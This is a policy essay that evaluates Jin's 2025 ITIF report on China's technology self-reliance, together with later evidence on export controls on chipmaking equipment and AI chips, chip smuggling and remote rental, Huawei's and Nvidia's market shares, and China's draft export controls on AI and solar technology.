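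The dispute is partly about money. ASML earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. CSIS also expects China to retaliate. When the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia, partly under American pressure, China's response disrupted supply chains as far away as Honda's plants in Mexico.

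Kilcrease's account shows that Japan and the Netherlands both controlled items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2023, so CSIS goes too far in arguing that they cannot. Its point about American capacity to negotiate is stronger. The Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals and has cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments. If Congress passes the MATCH Act with the 150-day deadline intact, the bureau will have about five months to win concessions that earlier officials did not get in almost four years.

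## The 2025 report: what the controls have achieved and how China is replacing foreign technology

Jin's 2025 report for ITIF discusses CSIA's protest in one paragraph. The rest covers what the Communist Party wants from technology and what might stop the Party from getting it. Jin judges that foreign controls constrain China, above all in chips, and that they have also intensified its push for self-reliance. Almost two years of further evidence mostly support her, though the controls on chipmaking equipment have worked quite differently from those on AI chips.

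### The party handbook and three aims

Jin's main source is an April 2022 party handbook, *The Total National Security Paradigm: A Study Outline*. Xi Jinping introduced this paradigm in 2014, when he told officials to take economic, cultural and technological threats as seriously as military ones. The section Jin translated for the Center for Strategic Translation covers technology security, the party's term for treating technological strength and independence as part of national security. According to the handbook, technological backwardness was a root cause of China's past defeats, and key technologies "cannot be bargained, bought, or begged for". It also admits that China's innovation system is inefficient, with duplicated spending and scattered research.

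Jin derives three aims from the handbook and other policy documents. China wants to preserve its existing strengths, such as electronics, solar panels and batteries. It wants to fix its weaknesses, of which her main example is semiconductors. It also wants to lead in new fields, above all AI. One of those other documents, known as Document 79, sets a 2027 deadline for ending dependence on Western information and communications technology.

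The sorting appears to be Jin's own. The handbook treats chips as a "choke point" but also lists them with AI and quantum information as frontiers to target. A drawback of her division is that chips and AI end up in separate parts of the report, and she never considers how a shortage of AI chips would affect Chinese AI. She attributes China's strength in AI to its companies' access to data and describes large language models as traditionally an American strength, though she thinks China may soon catch up.

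### Jin's evidence

Jin notes that Chinese companies rushed to import lithography machines and other tools from Dutch, Japanese and American firms. She takes this as evidence that the controls constrained them and as a sign of how much they relied on foreign equipment. Importing early was also a way to weaken the controls, since a machine that arrived before a ban could keep making chips after it.

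To show Beijing's determination, she compares $142 billion earmarked for semiconductors in China with $39 billion in the United States. The American figure is too low for this comparison because it covers only the CHIPS Act's manufacturing grants, leaving out the law's 25% tax credit for chip factories and up to $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees. The periods also differ. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates China's public funding at $150 billion, but counts from 2014, eight years before the American law. China has made a very large effort, but the ratio of almost four to one is unreliable.

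Jin also cites two reported breakthroughs, which she calls unsubstantiated. One is a state-funded laboratory's claim to have built a laser light source into a silicon chip, which could speed up data transfer between chips. The other is a Chinese DUV machine supposedly capable of making chips "at 8 nanometers and below". That report rested on a misreading of the machine's specifications. China's industry ministry listed it in September 2024 with a resolution of 65 nanometres and an overlay accuracy of 8 nanometres. Resolution is the size of the smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure, while overlay accuracy is how closely it aligns one layer with another. Leading factories were making 65-nanometre chips in the mid-2000s.

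In the passage on AI, Jin mentions a $5.5 million training cost for DeepSeek's R1 model, without vouching for it. As her endnote correctly states, the figure is for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. It covers only the computing for V3's training, at an assumed rental price, and leaves out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips, so the model is good evidence of Chinese engineering skill but not of independence from American chips.

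### Four obstacles

Jin sees four obstacles to Beijing's plans, and foreign pressure comes last. She starts with skills. China spent 3.3% of its GDP on education in 2021, against 4.3% in the United States, and the household registration system limits where people can live and work. Youth unemployment of 17% in October 2024 suggested a poor match between graduates and jobs. (Her figures for the two workforces, 740 million and 134 million, are not comparable, because the American one counts only full-time employees.)

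Capital is another problem. State-owned firms get a disproportionate share of credit although they are often less efficient than private ones, and local governments are deep in debt. The bureaucracy also wastes money. Jin reports that cronyism hampered Made in China 2025, and she cites a 2022 analysis of manufacturers' accounts that found little sign of higher productivity despite larger subsidies. That finding weakens her own use of the $142 billion figure, since spending on chips is a poor measure of progress in making them. According to CSIS, domestic chips met about 30% of Chinese demand in 2025, well short of the government's 70% target.

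The fourth obstacle includes export controls, sanctions and trade measures such as the EU's limits on Chinese bids for medical device contracts. Jin does not rank the four obstacles or estimate how much each contributes to China's difficulty. The other three would remain if Washington lifted every control, so American policy cannot explain all of China's slow progress in some technologies.

### What controls on equipment did

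Controls on manufacturing have had the clearest effect. CSIS finds that equipment restrictions have, in the near term, limited China's ability to produce chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, was producing 7-nanometre chips in volume by 2018. In *AI and the American Dream*, Senate testimony supporting stronger controls, Feith (2026) gives most of the credit to keeping EUV machines out of China since 2019.

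Huawei's AI chips are the best example. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire recalls that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. Washington then used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei had to rely on Chinese factories, and the equipment controls kept those factories from replacing TSMC. By McGuire's reading of its plans in autumn 2025, Huawei would not release a chip better than its existing best until the end of 2027. Even with the rule in place, many of Huawei's later chips came illegally from TSMC.

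The same controls have helped Chinese toolmakers, which supplied about 10–15% of the Chinese market before the controls tightened. CSIS reports that their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%, and reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. Beijing had pressed companies to buy Chinese for decades, with disappointing results, because foreign products were usually better. CSIS attributes the recent growth to customers, who began to value even weaker Chinese machines as insurance once they could lose their foreign suppliers overnight.

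CSIS thinks these gains probably came mostly from equipment for older generations of chips. Lithography machines remain the hardest equipment to replace. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines, but a laboratory machine is a long way from reliable mass production. Jin was right in 2025 to doubt that China could soon replace its foreign lithography suppliers.

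Feith rejects the idea that controls cause self-reliance. He points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions, and that its drive for independence in chips began long before the controls. The Center for Strategic Translation's notes support his second point, citing a 2006 government plan that warned core technologies "cannot be bought" and a 2016 strategy that called for domestic high-end chips and chipmaking equipment by 2020.

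This objection doesn't refute Jin's claim, because she says only that the controls intensified the push. CSIS's account of customers explains how they could have done so even though the policy had existed for years. But looser controls would not necessarily have left China weaker. Chinese chipmakers would have had fewer reasons to buy domestic tools, but also better foreign tools to use.

### What controls on AI chips did

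Nvidia has lost much of its Chinese market because of controls on finished chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share before the controls at about 95% in an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026 its share was 34%, and Huawei's was 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which cites the market research firm IDC. Four other Chinese companies had a combined 19%, bringing the Chinese total to 47% before counting several smaller companies that IDC also tracks. These figures are consistent with the estimate in Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) that Chinese suppliers now have over half the market.

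The IDC figures count chips, not computing power. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, a drop of about 530,000. Huawei's shipments rose from over 300,000 to 572,000, so it replaced at most about half of what Nvidia lost, even before accounting for chip quality. IDC does not say which Nvidia chips it counted.

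Huawei is nevertheless producing more than Washington expected. McGuire cited a Commerce Department estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but according to IDC it shipped more than that in the first half of the year. Some of those chips may have come from existing stock, but the Commerce estimate still looks too low.

Huawei is far behind American companies in computing power. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which expects American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. IDC's count for Huawei is higher, but the gap remains almost as large. If Huawei kept up its pace all year, it would ship about 1.1 million chips. Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, so those 1.1 million would equal 140,000 to 230,000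 B300s, or roughly 2–3% of American output.

Beijing now also restricts its own companies' purchases. When the Trump administration allowed sales of the H200, the Chinese government was already steering buyers towards domestic chips, and Feith says no H200s had reached China by April 2026. CSIS reports that Chinese officials were planning a cap on imports of advanced AI chips. Nvidia's falling share in 2026 is therefore partly Beijing's choice. This weakens Huang's argument that American sales would keep China dependent, because the Chinese government has been willing to refuse the chips. Feith suggests that Beijing also refused them because some buyers could already get better chips.

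### Smuggled and rented chips

Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

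*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the power they draw. Its public evidence is trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China, but this is weak evidence because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them. A legal shipment through Malaysia would produce the same mismatch. The prices are better evidence. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost on average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers, which suggests they contain AI hardware. The prices do not show whether a particular shipment was legal.

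Other Chinese companies got the chips without breaking any rule. Feith describes a gap that opened in May 2025, when the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing the parts that covered Chinese firms abroad. Subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time, until the Commerce Department issued guidance on 31 May 2026. Renting the chips remained legal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the department began mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew attention to them. The November rule on remote access followed, and on 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

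Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how much these channels matter by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. If the United States strictly policed smuggling and remote access and stopped licensing H200s, its lead in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030 that lead could grow to seventeenfold or shrink to fivefold, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production. Equipment controls therefore become more important over time, because they determine how much Chinese factories can produce once the other supplies are cut off.

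Despite the shortage, Chinese companies have built models strong enough to draw Washington's attention, such as Kimi K3. Chinese developers have also used distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, which takes less computing power than matching the stronger model from scratch. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek still describe the lack of advanced chips as their main constraint.

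Kimi K3 gives some support to Jin's expectation that China might soon rival the leaders in AI. It gives less support to her explanation, because it is a language model, and she gave language models as an example of an American strength. Self-reliance in chips does not explain such models either. Li finds that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models, which suggests that Chinese developers built theirs largely on American hardware.

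### China's own export controls

China has begun to protect its own technologies. It keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export and a longer list of those whose export it restricts. According to CSET, a revision in July 2025 added several techniques for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them.

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI and 12 in solar power. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the restrictions could cover AI models with 2 trillion or more parameters (weights), a size that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed. The ministries would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. The restrictions were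 still a draft open for public comment, although the headline says China "implements" them.

The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The exemption would therefore seem to cover models that anyone can download, which have been China's main way of spreading its AI abroad.

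The list closely matches two of the three aims Jin describes. Its solar items protect an established lead, and its AI items a position in a new field. The list also includes chips, a sector she classes as a weakness, but those entries cover design, including ways of stacking AI chips, and design was never Huawei's main difficulty. Jin does not discuss Chinese export controls in the report, although the first aim, to "preserve and fortify" existing advantages, gives Beijing an obvious reason to use them.

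### What Jin recommends

Jin ends with a one-sentence recommendation that Washington spend more on science, engineering and other fields, and support this with suitable trade, tax and regulatory policies. Export controls could come under trade or regulation, but she does not mention them there. She does not say whether the government should tighten or relax them, whether chips or equipment matter more, or how to deal with allies. Her 2022 article was more specific, naming the kinds of technology to withhold and the agencies to do the work.

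Some people who do discuss the controls share her preference for investment. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and that the government should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. However, CSIS reports that most of the CHIPS Act's research and development programme is on hold.
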